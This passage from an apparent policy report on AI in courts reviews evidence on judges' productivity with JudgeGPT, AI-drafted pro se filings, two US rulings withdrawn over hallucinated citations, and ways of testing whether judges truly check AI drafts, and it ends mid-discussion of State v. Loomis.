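Even the main estimate is hard to reconcile with how little the judges used the tool. It implies 462 extra cases a year for a judge who sent a little over 200 prompts in 40 weeks, or about two extra cases per prompt. Using the tool about five times a week is unlikely to have made judges a third more productive, although the course may have changed how they organised their work, or they may have shared useful templates with colleagues.

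The study's registered plan mentioned reducing backlogs as an aim but did not list closed cases among the outcomes. The researchers added this outcome when the administrative data became available. That was reasonable, but it gave them more freedom to choose how to analyse the data.

The trial provides good evidence that targeted training gets judges to use an AI system, but much weaker evidence that the system helps them close more cases. A court running its own trial could avoid most of these problems by counting the cases each judge closes, so that it could compare the randomly assigned groups directly. If judges are likely to share what they learn, the court could randomize the order in which whole districts start.

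### Appeals and the quality of opinions

A court can close more cases by deciding them carelessly, so Mehmood and colleagues also looked at appeals. At median exposure, the rate fell by about 0.17 appeals per 1,000 closed cases, from an average of 19.4, which is practically no change. The absence of a rise is mildly reassuring, but the data cover only the first year, and it may take several more to learn how many decisions higher courts reverse. The rate can also fall simply because appeals come later than closures. If a district closes extra cases in December and the losing parties appeal in January, the closures appear in one year's figures and the appeals in the next.

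To assess the writing, the researchers collected about 4,000 opinions that judges had submitted as part of their courses, but the main comparison of quality covers only 259 judges. Judges chose which opinions to submit, so the sample may show their best work rather than their usual work. Those who had just learned to polish text with JudgeGPT may have been especially likely to submit a polished opinion.

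A newer language model, GPT-5-mini, compared opinions each judge wrote before and after the course. It picked the later opinion as better in about 59% of comparisons for judges with targeted training and 42% for the control group, though under a cautious statistical test, the difference could still be due to chance. Two Pakistani lawyers checked 90 pairs without knowing which opinion came first. They agreed with the model in 71% of the comparisons where neither chose a tie, and with each other in 73%.

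The model's ratings of writing were therefore about as consistent as a second lawyer's would be. But it may rate prose higher when another language model helped write it, and neither the model nor the lawyers could check from an opinion alone whether the judge had got the facts right. The researchers found no clear change in the length or readability of opinions, or in gender or religious bias. They warn in an appendix that access without training may reduce quality, but the trial's estimates do not show this.

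The results also come from an older model. A current one would probably give better answers and might save more time. But judges gradually used JudgeGPT less. They sent 35,473 prompts in September 2024 and 3,232 in May 2026, when 234 of the 1,531 account holders logged in. Some may have moved to newer chatbots, but a court still can't assume that a gain in the first year will continue.

### Shenzhen and automatic transcription

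The figures from Shenzhen are larger but much less informative. Zheng (2026) reports in *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster* that each judge there handled an average of 744 cases in 2025, 249 more than the year before. The city's Intermediate People's Court, which built the AI system, published the figures in a social media post. The system covers 85 procedures, from filing to preparing documents.

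The court did not compare this increase with what would have happened without the system. Cases per judge also rise when more people sue, when judges retire, or when the court receives a batch of simple cases. Shenzhen's judges each handled 261 more cases than the average for Guangdong province, but that comparison covers only 2025. A more useful comparison would be how much the average rose elsewhere in the province over the same period. If other courts also handled 40% more cases, the system could account for at most a small part of Shenzhen's increase.

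Lou (2025), in *AI-assisted courts, trial efficiency, and judicial effectiveness*, used a stronger method, difference-in-differences, to study two other reforms in Chinese courts: automatic transcription of hearings and, later, trials without a clerk. The method subtracts the change in courts without a reform from the change in courts with it. For example, if hearings became 15% shorter in courts that adopted transcription and 5% shorter in the others, the estimated effect would be a reduction of 10 percentage points. This removes trends that affect all courts equally, which a before-and-after comparison can't do.

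Lou found that the reforms made trials more efficient and courts more effective without increasing the workload of judges and staff. The evidence came from judgments, livestreamed trials and internal records. The main remaining doubt is whether courts that adopted the technology early were already improving faster than the others. It is easier to believe that AI saves time in transcription than in drafting judgments, because transcription is a more limited task. A clerk no longer has to type everything a witness says, and anyone can check the transcript against the recording.

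### The cost of checking

A court's closure figures do not show how carefully judges checked the AI system's work, and they can make a judge who skips the check look more productive. Suppose a judge normally spends 60 minutes on a simple order. With a draft from the system, the judge spends 20 minutes checking it properly and 30 on the rest of the work. The order now takes 50 minutes, so the judge can complete 20% more orders in the same time. A colleague who skips the check needs only 30 minutes per order and can complete twice as many as before.

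Suppose that one draft in ten contains a serious mistake, which a proper check would catch and which otherwise takes four hours to correct on appeal. Skipping the check then adds an average of 24 minutes of later work per order, bringing the total to 54 minutes. The careful judge is faster overall, but the extra work caused by skipping checks appears in another court's figures. If the losing party can't afford to appeal, the mistake doesn't appear in any court's figures, and that party bears all the consequences.

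The Los Angeles experiment avoided this problem by timing whole reviews, so the 26% of time that students saved with the Default Assistant already accounts for the time they spent checking. A court could similarly record how long judges take to review drafts and have someone else recheck a random sample in full. Very short review times would be a warning, although recorded times can also be too long if a judge leaves a draft open while doing something else.

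The number of cases a court closes also depends on which ones it takes first. If judges are rewarded for closing cases, they can deal with undisputed claims first and leave disputed ones, such as the homeowner's claim over a leaking roof, until next year. A case may also close because the claimant gave up or settled, as probably happened with some of the diesel appeals that OLGA helped to sort. Courts should therefore report closures by type of case and by how each case ended, along with the age of the cases still waiting.

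### Do faster courts attract more cases?

A backlog shrinks only if the court closes more cases than it receives. In theory, a faster court could receive more cases or fewer. A builder who expects to wait four years for a judgment may write off an unpaid invoice, but sue if the wait is four months. This adds to the court's work, but it also gives the builder access to justice that the delay had denied. But a homeowner who knows the court is slow can refuse to pay and hope the builder gives up. A faster court makes stalling less attractive, so some debtors will pay before anyone sues.

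The JudgeGPT trial does not settle which effect is stronger, because Mehmood and colleagues estimated the effect on closures and appeals but not on new filings. There is much better evidence that filings can also grow because AI makes them easier to write.

### Self-represented claims in the United States

*Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) examines more than 4.5 million civil cases in US federal courts, excluding those brought by prisoners. For about two decades, people without lawyers accounted for about 11% of cases, even during the 2008 financial crisis. By the 2025 fiscal year, their share had risen to 16.8%. It grew most for claims that depend mainly on a well-organised account of what happened, such as civil rights complaints, consumer credit disputes and foreclosures. Their share showed essentially no increase in patent or securities fraud cases, which demand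 more expertise.

Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that self-represented people filed an average of about 23,000 suits a year from 2005 to 2022, and 41,490 in 2025. eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026) reports another 29,323 for 2026 as of May. The annual rate is about 44,000 if that count starts in October, as the federal fiscal year does, or about 70,000 if it starts in January.

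These cases also generated more work. In the second quarter of 2025, self-represented cases produced 158% more motions, responses, orders and other docket entries per court in their first 180 days than the average before capable AI models arrived. The increase came from both more cases and more activity in each. The cases did not finish any faster, so a shorter wait for judgment can't explain why more people were suing.

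Shah and Levy do not claim to prove that AI caused the growth, because everyone gained access to the same chatbots at about the same time, leaving no comparison group. They ran an AI detector on 1,600 complaints, and the share flagged as containing AI-written text rose from 1% in 2023 to 18% in early 2026. The detector wrongly flagged only one of 800 complaints written before capable chatbots existed.

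*The New Pro Se* (2026), a separate analysis of about 2.8 million federal filings, found a similar rise in the self-represented share, from 11.3% to 16.9%. It estimates that 13.9% of recent complaints in two fast-growing categories, excluding those on standard forms, show signs of AI drafting. But the number of self-represented suits above the old yearly average made up about 45% of all such suits in 2025. Either a lot of AI help goes undetected, such as a chatbot advising someone to sue, or something else is also increasing the number of suits.

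AI-text detectors are unreliable on court filings. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses*, from November 2026, one detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same complaints from Santa Clara County, California, depending on its settings. The Stanford researchers calibrated their own estimate against filings with invented citations, which almost certainly involved AI, and against filings written before ChatGPT. They found signs of AI drafting in more than a third of the Santa Clara complaints they examined from 2026, up from almost none in 2022.

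*The New Pro Se* found that complaints flagged as AI-written were more likely than others to be dismissed, and ended at earlier stages. Some of the people who filed them may have had a valid grievance that the chatbot presented badly. An early dismissal takes less time than a trial but still counts as a closed case. A large increase in weak claims could therefore make a court look more productive while other litigants wait longer.

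### Germany's social courts

The evidence from Germany is mostly reports from judges, not counts of AI-written filings. The most specific reports concern the social courts, which decide disputes over benefits such as unemployment pay. NRV (2026), a German judges' association, describes people submitting chatbot-written documents without checking them, including some with false or invented content. Some chatbots tell users to seek an urgent court order before they have even applied to the job centre for the benefit. Others don't mention that a person must register as unemployed before receiving unemployment pay. The court then has to handle a case that a correct answer from the chatbot might have prevented. Claimants who rely on chatbots also increasingly ignore the court's requests for documents.

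The president of the Federal Social Court has also spoken of a growing number of applications written with AI, according to a parliamentary question from the AfD party, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (von Zons, Birghan and colleagues, 2026). Hesse's higher social court reported that new cases remained high in the first quarter of 2026 (Hessisches Landessozialgericht, 2026). Benefit cuts, new laws or a weak economy could also bring people to these courts, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole caseload to AI.

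Ralph Guise-Rübe, the president of Hanover's regional court, expects AI to have the opposite effect in civil law. In *One third fewer judges* (Möllenbrock, 2026), he predicts that apps will settle many disputes over tenancies, neighbours and utility bills before they reach a court, and that Germany could need a third fewer judges by 2035. There is little sign of this so far. An average civil claim in the district courts takes almost 18 months, three months longer than two years earlier, according to the same article.

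Both developments could happen in turn. A chatbot adds to the court's work when it writes a convincing complaint for a hopeless case, and reduces that work when it accurately explains why the case is hopeless. Which happens more often will depend on how good the advice is and whether both parties trust it enough to settle.

### When the backlog would clear

Suppose a Pakistani district receives 29,200 new cases a year, closes the same number, and has a backlog of 10,000. If JudgeGPT really allows it to close 1,848 more a year, and filings stay the same, the backlog will be gone in about 5.4 years (10,000 / 1,848). The average district's actual backlog is about 15,000 cases, and clearing it would take just over 8 years.

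If filings rise by a share *h*, the time in years becomes:

T = 10,000 / (1,848 − 29,200 × h)

The formula works only while the denominator is positive. The table shows how quickly a rise in filings cancels the gain.

| Filings | Extra new cases per year | What happens to the backlog |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | Clears in 5.4 years |
| One-off rise of 3% | 876 | Clears in 10.3 years |
| One-off rise of 6.3% | About 1,840 | Stays at about 10,000 |
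| One-off rise of 10% | 2,920 | Grows by about 1,070 a year |
| Rise of 2% every year | 584 in the first year, then more | Falls to about 8,000 in three years, then grows |

In the last row, the court appears to succeed for three years. By the end of the sixth, its backlog is larger than at the start, even though judges are still closing 1,848 more cases a year than before. To keep up with steady growth, the court would need a new improvement every few years.

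A rise of 6.3% is plausible. US federal courts receive about 300,000 new civil suits a year, according to ABA Journal's *With support from AI, more pro se cases hit court dockets*. Self-represented people filed about 18,500 more suits in 2025 than in an average year before 2023, which is roughly 6% of that total. Some of them might otherwise have hired a lawyer and sued anyway, so the net increase may be smaller. The effect on judges' time also depends on how much work each new case requires. If a new case takes half as long as an average one, filings could rise by about 12.6% before they used up all the time JudgeGPT had saved.

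## Making sure the judge's review is real

If a court closes more cases after adopting an AI system, the system may be helping its judges, or the judges may have stopped checking its output. The second can happen even when a human is required to make the decision. According to heise online's *Artificial intelligence in court*, Germany's federal government lists the human tendency to trust automated suggestions blindly as a risk of AI in the courts, and relies on human supervision and training to control it. But the supervisors have the same tendency, so a court needs evidence that they catch the system's errors.

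### Do oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green argues that such rules can do harm. He read 41 laws, guidance papers and other documents. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven demand "meaningful" human involvement without defining it. An agency can get round a ban on purely automated decisions by adding an employee who approves everything. Discretion helps only if people override the algorithm in the right cases, and Green concludes from earlier experiments that they usually override it in the wrong ones.

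Green's larger complaint is that these rules protect bad tools. If everyone believes a human will catch the errors, an agency can adopt a system it should have improved or rejected. This is human-washing, the use of nominal human review to make a flawed automated process look legitimate. It also shifts blame from the system to the people using it. After Detroit police arrested a man because of a plainly wrong facial recognition match, the police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, despite having admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time.

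Green finds a contradiction in *Loomis*, the Wisconsin ruling on COMPAS. The court upheld the sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the risk score. But there is no reason to show a judge a score that may never change a sentence, and if the score may change it, the judge's independent view no longer protects the defendant from a bad score.

One reply is that Green's evidence comes mostly from predictions. Green points out that judging the quality of a prediction is harder than making one, which is true of bail. But checking a date against a cited page isn't harder than finding the date, and the students in the Los Angeles experiment corrected most of their assistant's mistakes. Another reply is that some overrides that look harmful have a lawful purpose, such as leniency towards young offenders in Virginia.

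Neither reply justifies a rule that merely requires a human signature. Green doesn't propose removing the human, but would require an agency to publish evidence that people can supervise a particular tool on a particular task, and to win public approval, before using the tool. A court that must keep a judge can adopt the first requirement immediately by testing its reviewers before relying on them.

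### How often people accept wrong advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites a randomised experiment with 2,784 people as evidence of automation bias. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) describe the experiment in *Bias in the Loop*. They paid online workers to check emissions figures that an AI system had supposedly taken from company reports, but they had written these suggestions themselves so that they could control the errors. Each worker saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong figure.

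Some workers had to supply the right figure whenever they marked one as wrong, while the others only had to mark it. Those who had to supply the figure made fewer corrections and let more errors through. The safety report mentions this effect but omits that these workers rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no lower (68%, against 66% for the others). For a court, as with the default judgments in Los Angeles, missed errors matter more than needless corrections.

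The type of error mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of slips such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of errors that broke a definition shown on the screen. A bonus for the most accurate workers made no real difference. People who disliked AI caught more errors than people who liked it, although more than half of the participants had not taken the attitude survey.

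The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't separate trust in the machine from the difficulty of the task. A worker who missed a broken definition might have made the same mistake without the suggestion. Most workers evidently did some checking, because a worker who accepted every suggestion would have scored 43%.

Judges also differ from online workers in skill and motive. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it tested experts on tasks from their own jobs. Where other studies of experts doing such tasks did find the bias, it was much weaker than among online workers. The counts are slightly unreliable, since the groups they describe add up to ten studies that found bias, not nine. This evidence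 doesn't show how judges behave, but it suggests that the alarming results come partly from people with little reason to care about the answer.

The bail studies even suggest the opposite, because judges there often rejected advice that would have improved their decisions. Police officers, however, have trusted a system too much. Green cites research on live facial recognition in London, where operators judged the system's matches to be correct three times as often as they actually were. A court therefore can't assume that its judges will trust a system too much or too little, and a general warning against one mistake could push them toward the other.

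### Why a draft may be harder to reject than a score

Rejecting a draft judgment takes far more work than ignoring a score. If having to type one correct number discourages people from correcting an AI, having to rewrite ten pages probably discourages them more.

A draft also contains many separate statements, and its worst errors resemble the ones that workers caught 31% of the time. A wrong date conflicts with a document the judge can check, but a real precedent cited for something it never decided looks fine to anyone who doesn't know the case. A judge may suspect weak reasoning when a human assistant's prose is clumsy, but a language model writes equally well whether it is right or wrong.

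However, a judge with enough time and good page references can check a draft against the file, so judges might review drafts better than they review scores. The studies above don't settle this, because none of them had judges review draft judgments, and Liu and Li's experiment with real judges produced mixed evidence. A court could test this by giving its judges drafts with known errors.

### Two American orders

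In the summer of 2025, two federal judges withdrew rulings that contained AI errors. One of them, Julien Neals in New Jersey, had refused on 30 June to dismiss a lawsuit by investors against the drug company CorMedix. On 22 July the defendants' lawyers sent the court a list of mistakes in his opinion. Summarising the list in a letter to Neals, Grassley (2025), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, wrote that the opinion attributed two statements to the defendants that were not in its sources, quoted passages from rulings that did not contain them, and reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases they had actually dismissed. Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research, despite a ban that his chambers had communicated only orally.

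Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes on 20 July. Wingate (2025) later explained that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order. The state's lawyers reported errors within two days, and the court replaced the order. The corrected version still cited an appeal ruling that does not exist, according to Robinson (2026) in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge's orders cite fabricated parties*.

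The table lists the main errors, the check that would have exposed each one, and the last step at which the judge's chambers should have caught it.

| Error | Check that exposes it | Last step that should have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Mississippi: 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case | Compare the names with the complaint | Judge's reading before signing |
| Mississippi: four phrases that the state law does not contain | Search the text of the law | Judge's reading before signing |
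| Mississippi: sworn statements from four people who do not appear in the record | Find each statement in the file | Second reader |
| Mississippi: a claim, without evidence, that three colleges had cancelled programmes | Ask for the page that supports it | Second reader |
| Mississippi: a non-existent appeal ruling | Look up every citation | Citation check, repeated before the corrected order |
| New Jersey: two statements wrongly attributed to the defendants | Open the documents cited for them | Second reader |
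| New Jersey: false quotations from real rulings, and reversed outcomes | Read each ruling | Citation check |

A program that only checks whether a cited case exists would have caught just one of these seven. Most of the Mississippi errors concerned the parties, the evidence and the wording of the law. The false quotations in New Jersey were attributed to real cases.

Both judges said an early draft had reached the public record without the usual review, which includes a citation-checking tool. But The Washington Times (2025) reported that both had signed the rulings, so the last check failed as well. According to the AI Incident Database, Bruce Green, who directs Fordham University's law and ethics centre, asked whether it was "just an incredible coincidence" that the two drafts released by mistake both involved misuse of AI. Chambers may release unchecked drafts more often than anyone knows,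 and people may notice only when a draft contains something as obvious as an invented plaintiff. The skipped review also can't explain the non-existent ruling in the corrected order, because by then the court knew the first version was unreliable.

In October 2026 a federal appeals court cancelled a preliminary injunction that Wingate had issued against the same law, and gave the case to another judge. Robinson reports that the majority relied on the fabrications and on what it considered misreadings of Supreme Court precedent. Law360's *5th Circ. Judge Hints Court Order With AI Errors Can't Stand* reports that one appeals judge had asked at the hearing whether the panel could be confident that the made-up citations did not sway the result. The appeals court did not decide whether the law was constitutional, but Arrington's *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry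 Wingate* (2026) explains that the state can enforce it again while the case continues. The teachers and students who had won the injunction lost its protection partly because of mistakes they had not made.

In both cases, as in *FJL v TGO*, lawyers for the losing side found the errors. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Two Federal Judges Apologize For Issuing Opinions With AI Hallucinations* (2025) recommends that litigants check every adverse ruling for invented material, since this costs less than an appeal. That is sensible advice for a party with a lawyer, but it doesn't help a debtor who never answered the claim, and the winning side has little reason to look for errors.

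### What the two judges changed

Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches the judge, and has staff attach a printed copy of every cited case to the final draft. The printouts should stop invented citations, because staff can't print a case that doesn't exist. They help stop false quotations only if someone reads them, and they don't help with invented plaintiffs, which the second clerk has to catch by comparing the draft with the court file.

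Neals put the ban on AI into writing and strengthened the review of opinions. A written ban is clearer than a spoken one, but someone still has to notice when an intern breaks it, so a court needs the same checks with or without a ban. A complete ban is also hard to define because ordinary legal research tools now include AI, as Neals acknowledged. Other judges and law professors think chambers should learn to use the technology instead, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judges’ AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025).

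The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) sent interim guidance to all federal judges on 31 July, after both faulty rulings. It recommends that users independently verify everything an AI system produces. Few judges would disagree, but the advice is of little use to a judge who has forty drafts to sign and too little time to check them all.

### A procedure for checking

The court should therefore start by measuring how long a full check takes, which it can do by observing a few judges. If a check takes 20 minutes and a judge has six hours a day for checking, the judge can properly review 18 drafts a day. If the court assigns 40, it leaves the judge an average of nine minutes for each and forces the judge to skip more than half of the check.

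The judge should also write a short reason for accepting a draft, not only for overriding it. Some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval only for overrides. The emissions experiment suggests that people disagree less when disagreeing takes more work than agreeing. The reason for accepting should identify the point that decided the case and the page that supports it. In the builder's case, the judge might write that the email on page 41 shows a complaint about the leak on 3 March.

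A second person should then check the citations, starting from the sources and without seeing the first reader's notes. If two readers each catch 82% of simple slips, and their misses are unrelated, together they catch about 97%. If each catches 31% of errors about rules, together they catch only 52%. The real figures are probably lower because readers are likely to miss the same errors, especially if both rely on the same checking tool. A second reader is therefore a good safeguard against invented cases but a poor one against subtle misreadings of the law, which the judge has to look for. The judge will have more time to do this if somebody else has checked the quotations.

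### What an agreement rate can show

These steps leave records, but a hurried judge can fill them in without doing the work, or have a language model fill them in. Courts may then be tempted to rely on how often judges agree with the system.

Suppose the system is right in 95 of 100 cases, each with two possible outcomes, and the judge agrees with it in 98. The judge overrode it only twice, so the judge caught at most two of its five errors and issued at least three wrong decisions. If both overrides were mistakes, the judge caught none of the errors, and seven of the 100 decisions are wrong.

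Green notes that some official guidance would treat decisions as automated if the human agrees with the machine too often. Requiring a set number of overrides would be a bad way to prevent that. If the system makes five errors in every 100 cases and the court requires ten overrides, at least five of them will replace a right answer with a wrong one. A judge who agrees with this system in 98 cases leaves at least three errors uncorrected, but the same rate of agreement would be right if the system made only two errors and the judge overrode both.

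The calculation also assumes that the court knows how often the system is right, but in most disputes nobody knows this. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) describe a related problem with enforcing Europe's oversight rules: it is hard to prove that a reviewer trusted a machine too much if nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. They also argue that the Act makes the system's maker responsible for alerting reviewers to automation bias, although some of the causes lie with the organisation that uses the system. A court's deadlines are one example.

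### Planting known errors

A court can work around the missing answers by planting errors itself. It takes copies of closed cases, adds drafts with known mistakes, and has judges review them as they would live ones. Bengio and colleagues mention similar "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically tests whether its staff depend too much on AI. A court should use only closed cases, because an error planted in a live case could end up in a judgment.

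The mistakes should include kinds that people tend to miss. A wrong date is easy to plant but also easy to find, so the test also needs drafts that omit an important email or cite a real case for the opposite of what it decided. Some drafts should contain no mistakes, because otherwise a judge who rejected every draft would get full marks.

Suppose the reviewers catch 48 of 60 planted errors, or 80%, and the court's target is 90%. Chance affects any result from 60 errors, so the court needs a range. A standard formula, Wilson's interval, gives it:

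(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here *p* is the share of planted errors caught (0.8), *n* is the number planted (60), and *z* is 1.96 for a 95% interval. The result is about 68% to 88%. The whole range is below the 90% target, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the reviewers' shortfall.

It is harder to show that reviewers meet the target than that they miss it. If they catch 54 of 60 errors, exactly 90%, the range runs from about 80% to 95%, so their true rate could still be well below the target. They would have to catch at least 59 for the whole range to lie above 90%. A court that wants a firm answer therefore needs to test with more than 60 errors or set a lower target.

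The test may also overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because they could look harder when they know that errors are common. If one in 20 real drafts contains a serious error, a test with the same rate would need 1,200 files to include 60 errors, and few courts could run a test that large. Somewhat reassuringly, Beck and colleagues found that showing workers three wrong suggestions at the start did not change how many later errors they caught.

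A court that misses its target should look at which errors its judges missed. If they missed errors of every kind, they probably need more time. If they caught incorrect dates but missed misread precedents, the system should draft only the facts and leave the legal analysis to the judges. Courts usually respond with more training, but Green cites research in which training reduced automation bias without eliminating it, so the court has to run the test again afterwards.

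### Practice without the system

Even a careful reviewer can lose the skill that the review depends on. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors became about 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI three months after they had started using it. They describe this research as early, and a comparison over time can't rule out other causes. Judges may also keep their skills longer than doctors reading images, or lose them in ways that are harder to notice. But a similar loss is plausible, because a judge who only corrects drafts no longer practises deciding what a case is about, and needs that skill to see when a draft has missed the point.

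To guard against this, a court could pick one case in 20 at random for judges to handle unaided, which gives up about 5% of the time the system saves. The court could also compare these cases with the rest to see whether they take longer or turn out worse. New judges should probably handle more unaided cases, since they have yet to acquire the skill.

### Cost, resistance and independence

The most common objection will be that this testing and checking uses up the time the system was meant to save. The testing takes fairly little time. A yearly test with 120 files, half of them containing an error, takes 40 hours at 20 minutes per file, or two hours for each judge in a court of 20. Most of the time goes to the daily checking. If that uses up all the time saved on a task, then the system was saving time only because judges skipped the check.

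Judges may also resist being tested, because a poor result could embarrass them and a losing party might use it to attack their past judgments. The test is also too small to grade individual judges. In a court of ten judges, 60 planted errors leave six for each, and a judge who catches four of the six could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 30% to 90%. The court should therefore publish only the combined result and show each judge the errors that he or she missed. The drawback is that a judge who never reads the drafts can go unnoticed if the court's average is good. Finding that judge would require a much longer test.

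Independence is the most serious concern. If a justice ministry ran the tests and used the results in promotions, judges would have a reason to review drafts the way the ministry preferred. The judges of the court should therefore choose the files and decide the correct answers themselves, and use only errors on which they all agree. Requiring written reasons only when judges depart from the system also threatens independence, because it pressures them to follow the system. Requiring reasons for acceptance as well removes much of that pressure.

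Green would add that a court could pass every test and still be using a tool it should have rejected. Planted errors show whether judges notice a wrong date or a false citation, but not whether it is fair to jail people based on a risk score or whether a cut-off is too harsh. Better review could make such a tool harder to criticise, because the court could point to its good test results. A court should therefore decide whether the tool is acceptable before testing how well judges supervise it.

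## Telling the parties and letting them object

The parties can often find mistakes that a court's own checks miss, because they know the facts and have money or freedom at stake. Lawyers for the losing side found the invented plaintiffs in the Mississippi case. But an invented plaintiff is obvious to anyone who knows the case, and parties can't tell from most judgments whether an AI system played a part.

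Suppose the judge in the builder's case finds that the homeowner first complained about the leak in June, because the system's chronology left out the email of 3 March. To challenge that finding, the homeowner needs to know that the court used a system, at which step, and what the system produced. The homeowner also needs a way to get a fresh decision on the point.

A homeowner who knows none of this will probably assume that the judge read the email and thought it unimportant. The appeal will then attack the judge's assessment of the evidence, which appeal courts are reluctant to disturb. A homeowner who has seen the chronology can point out that page 41 is missing. It also matters which step the system performed, because a bad transcript garbles what a witness said, while a bad summary leaves it out. Seeing the chronology achieves little if the court's only response is that a judge has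 already reviewed it. Whoever decides the point again should start from the email itself, without the system's version on the screen, since a first draft tends to anchor its reader.

Objections are much more useful before the judgment than after it. Adding a missing email to a chronology takes a minute, while an appeal can cost more than a small claim is worth. Parties using the American Arbitration Association's AI arbitrator already correct its summaries during the case.

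### How much to disclose

Courts in many countries promise "transparency" about AI, but each court still has to decide what information it will disclose. Lim and Akdemir (2026), in *Same Words, Different Worlds*, compare courts in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and China, and argue that such shared terms hide fundamentally different meanings.

The easiest choice is a general notice, such as a page on the court's website that lists its systems and what they do. One page covers every case, and journalists and researchers can use it to ask whether the court tested its tools. But the homeowner can't learn from it whether the court used a system in this case, and few homeowners will read it.

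Notifying the parties in each case solves that problem, and court software can add the notice to letters automatically. If a system is used in every case, however, the notice may become a standard paragraph that nobody reads. Some losing parties will treat it as a reason to object to everything. Some judges may avoid a useful tool, or use one privately, so they don't have to mention it. The court can make the notice more useful by naming only systems that did part of the work on the case, and leaving out spell-checkers and search boxes.

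A court can also disclose the AI system's output, such as a chronology, summary or score. This probably exposes more errors than any other kind of disclosure, because each side will look for entries that hurt its case. It works less well for scores, since a defendant who sees "8 out of 10" can't tell what produced the 8. Disclosing draft reasons is harder still, because they would show the parties a result that the judge may have considered and rejected, and the losing side would quote the draft on appeal.

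The fullest disclosure includes the version of the model and the prompts, which are the instructions the judge or staff gave the system. Prompts can greatly affect the output. Asking for the weaknesses in the homeowner's defence produces a different document from asking for the weaknesses on both sides, and in Suttle and Lillis's tests, swapping the order of the arguments sometimes changed the winner. An expert who knows the prompt and version can try to reproduce the output, although a language model may answer the same prompt differently the second time. But few parties to a small claim could use this information. Prompts can also reveal what a judge was thinking halfway through a case, and a lawyer who knows how the court prompts its system can write documents to suit it.

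Most courts would do best to routinely provide a general notice, a notice in each case and the factual output. If a system drafted the reasons, the notice should mention this without including the draft. Courts should also record prompts and versions every time, because nobody can create a reliable record afterwards. In the South African school case, a log might have settled whether AI had produced the false citations. Courts should release the prompts and versions only to a party who gives a specific reason to suspect a problem.

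### The comparison with law clerks

Judges will object that nobody makes them disclose their clerks' drafts. That secrecy is useful because it lets judges try out arguments safely and clerks write more frankly. The judge signs the final reasons, and the parties can challenge those. If this is enough protection when a recent law graduate writes the first draft, it should arguably be enough when software does.

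One reply is that much of what a system produces, such as a risk score or a chronology, is closer to information about the case than to a draft opinion. A fair procedure normally lets the parties answer information that the judge uses, and giving them a chronology reveals nothing about the judge's deliberations.

Another reply is that a clerk who misunderstands a time limit affects one judge's cases for a year or two, but a system can repeat the mistake in every courtroom that uses it. Parties can help uncover that pattern only if they know the system was involved. Also, if a clerk's brother owned the building company, the homeowner could object to the conflict of interest and ask for a different clerk. A homeowner can raise a similar concern about a system's maker only after learning whose system it is.

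These replies don't cover draft reasons, for which the judges' objection remains strong. Hidden human help can also cause trouble. In the arbitration Milo described, the losing side learned of the assistant's drafting only from the bill. That may be a reason to be more open about clerks, rather than less open about software.

### The secret score in *State v. Loomis*

The Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) concerned a defendant who saw a system's scores but not how it calculated them. Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. Loomis denied it and pleaded guilty to two less serious charges, trying to flee a traffic officer and driving a vehicle without its owner's consent. The report prepared for sentencing included a COMPAS assessment, which rated his risk of pretrial, general and violent reoffending from one to ten.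 He scored high on all three.

The report included a warning that these scores were not meant to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The prosecutor still presented them as factors in sentencing. The judge ruled out probation because of the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history and the risk assessment, and imposed a total of six years in prison and five under supervision.

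Loomis argued that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because its maker, Northpointe, kept the formula as a trade secret. He relied on *Gardner v Florida*, a 1977 case in which a judge had imposed a death sentence partly on information the defence never saw. The Wisconsin court thought the comparison imperfect because Loomis had the same copy of the assessment as the judge, including 21 questions and answers about his record, one of which listed 12 earlier arrests. He could correct any wrong answer, or argue that other facts made the score misleading.

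This reasoning is only half convincing. If Loomis had really had two arrests, he could have proved it, but he couldn't have shown how far the score should fall. If the formula gave arrests too much weight, he had no way to find out. Because the formula was secret, the two sides couldn't even agree on how it used gender. Loomis said that COMPAS treated being a man as a risk factor, while the state said that it only compared each offender with others of the same sex. The court accepted the use of gender as an aid to accuracy without settling which account was right.

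Justice Shirley Abrahamson, who agreed with the result, complained that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and got few answers. The court had also refused to let Northpointe file a brief. "The court needed all the help it could get," Abrahamson wrote. The secret may not have been worth much protection. Abrahamson cited a study in which a model using only sex, age, age at first arrest and number of earlier arrests performed as well as COMPAS.

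A court can order a company to show a formula to an expert. Such an order would help less with a language model, because its makers can't fully explain why it gave a particular answer. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi suggest that opacity may be one reason machine learning has spread so little in criminal risk assessment.

The Wisconsin court allowed judges to consider the score within the limits described earlier, and required every sentencing report with a COMPAS assessment to carry five cautions:

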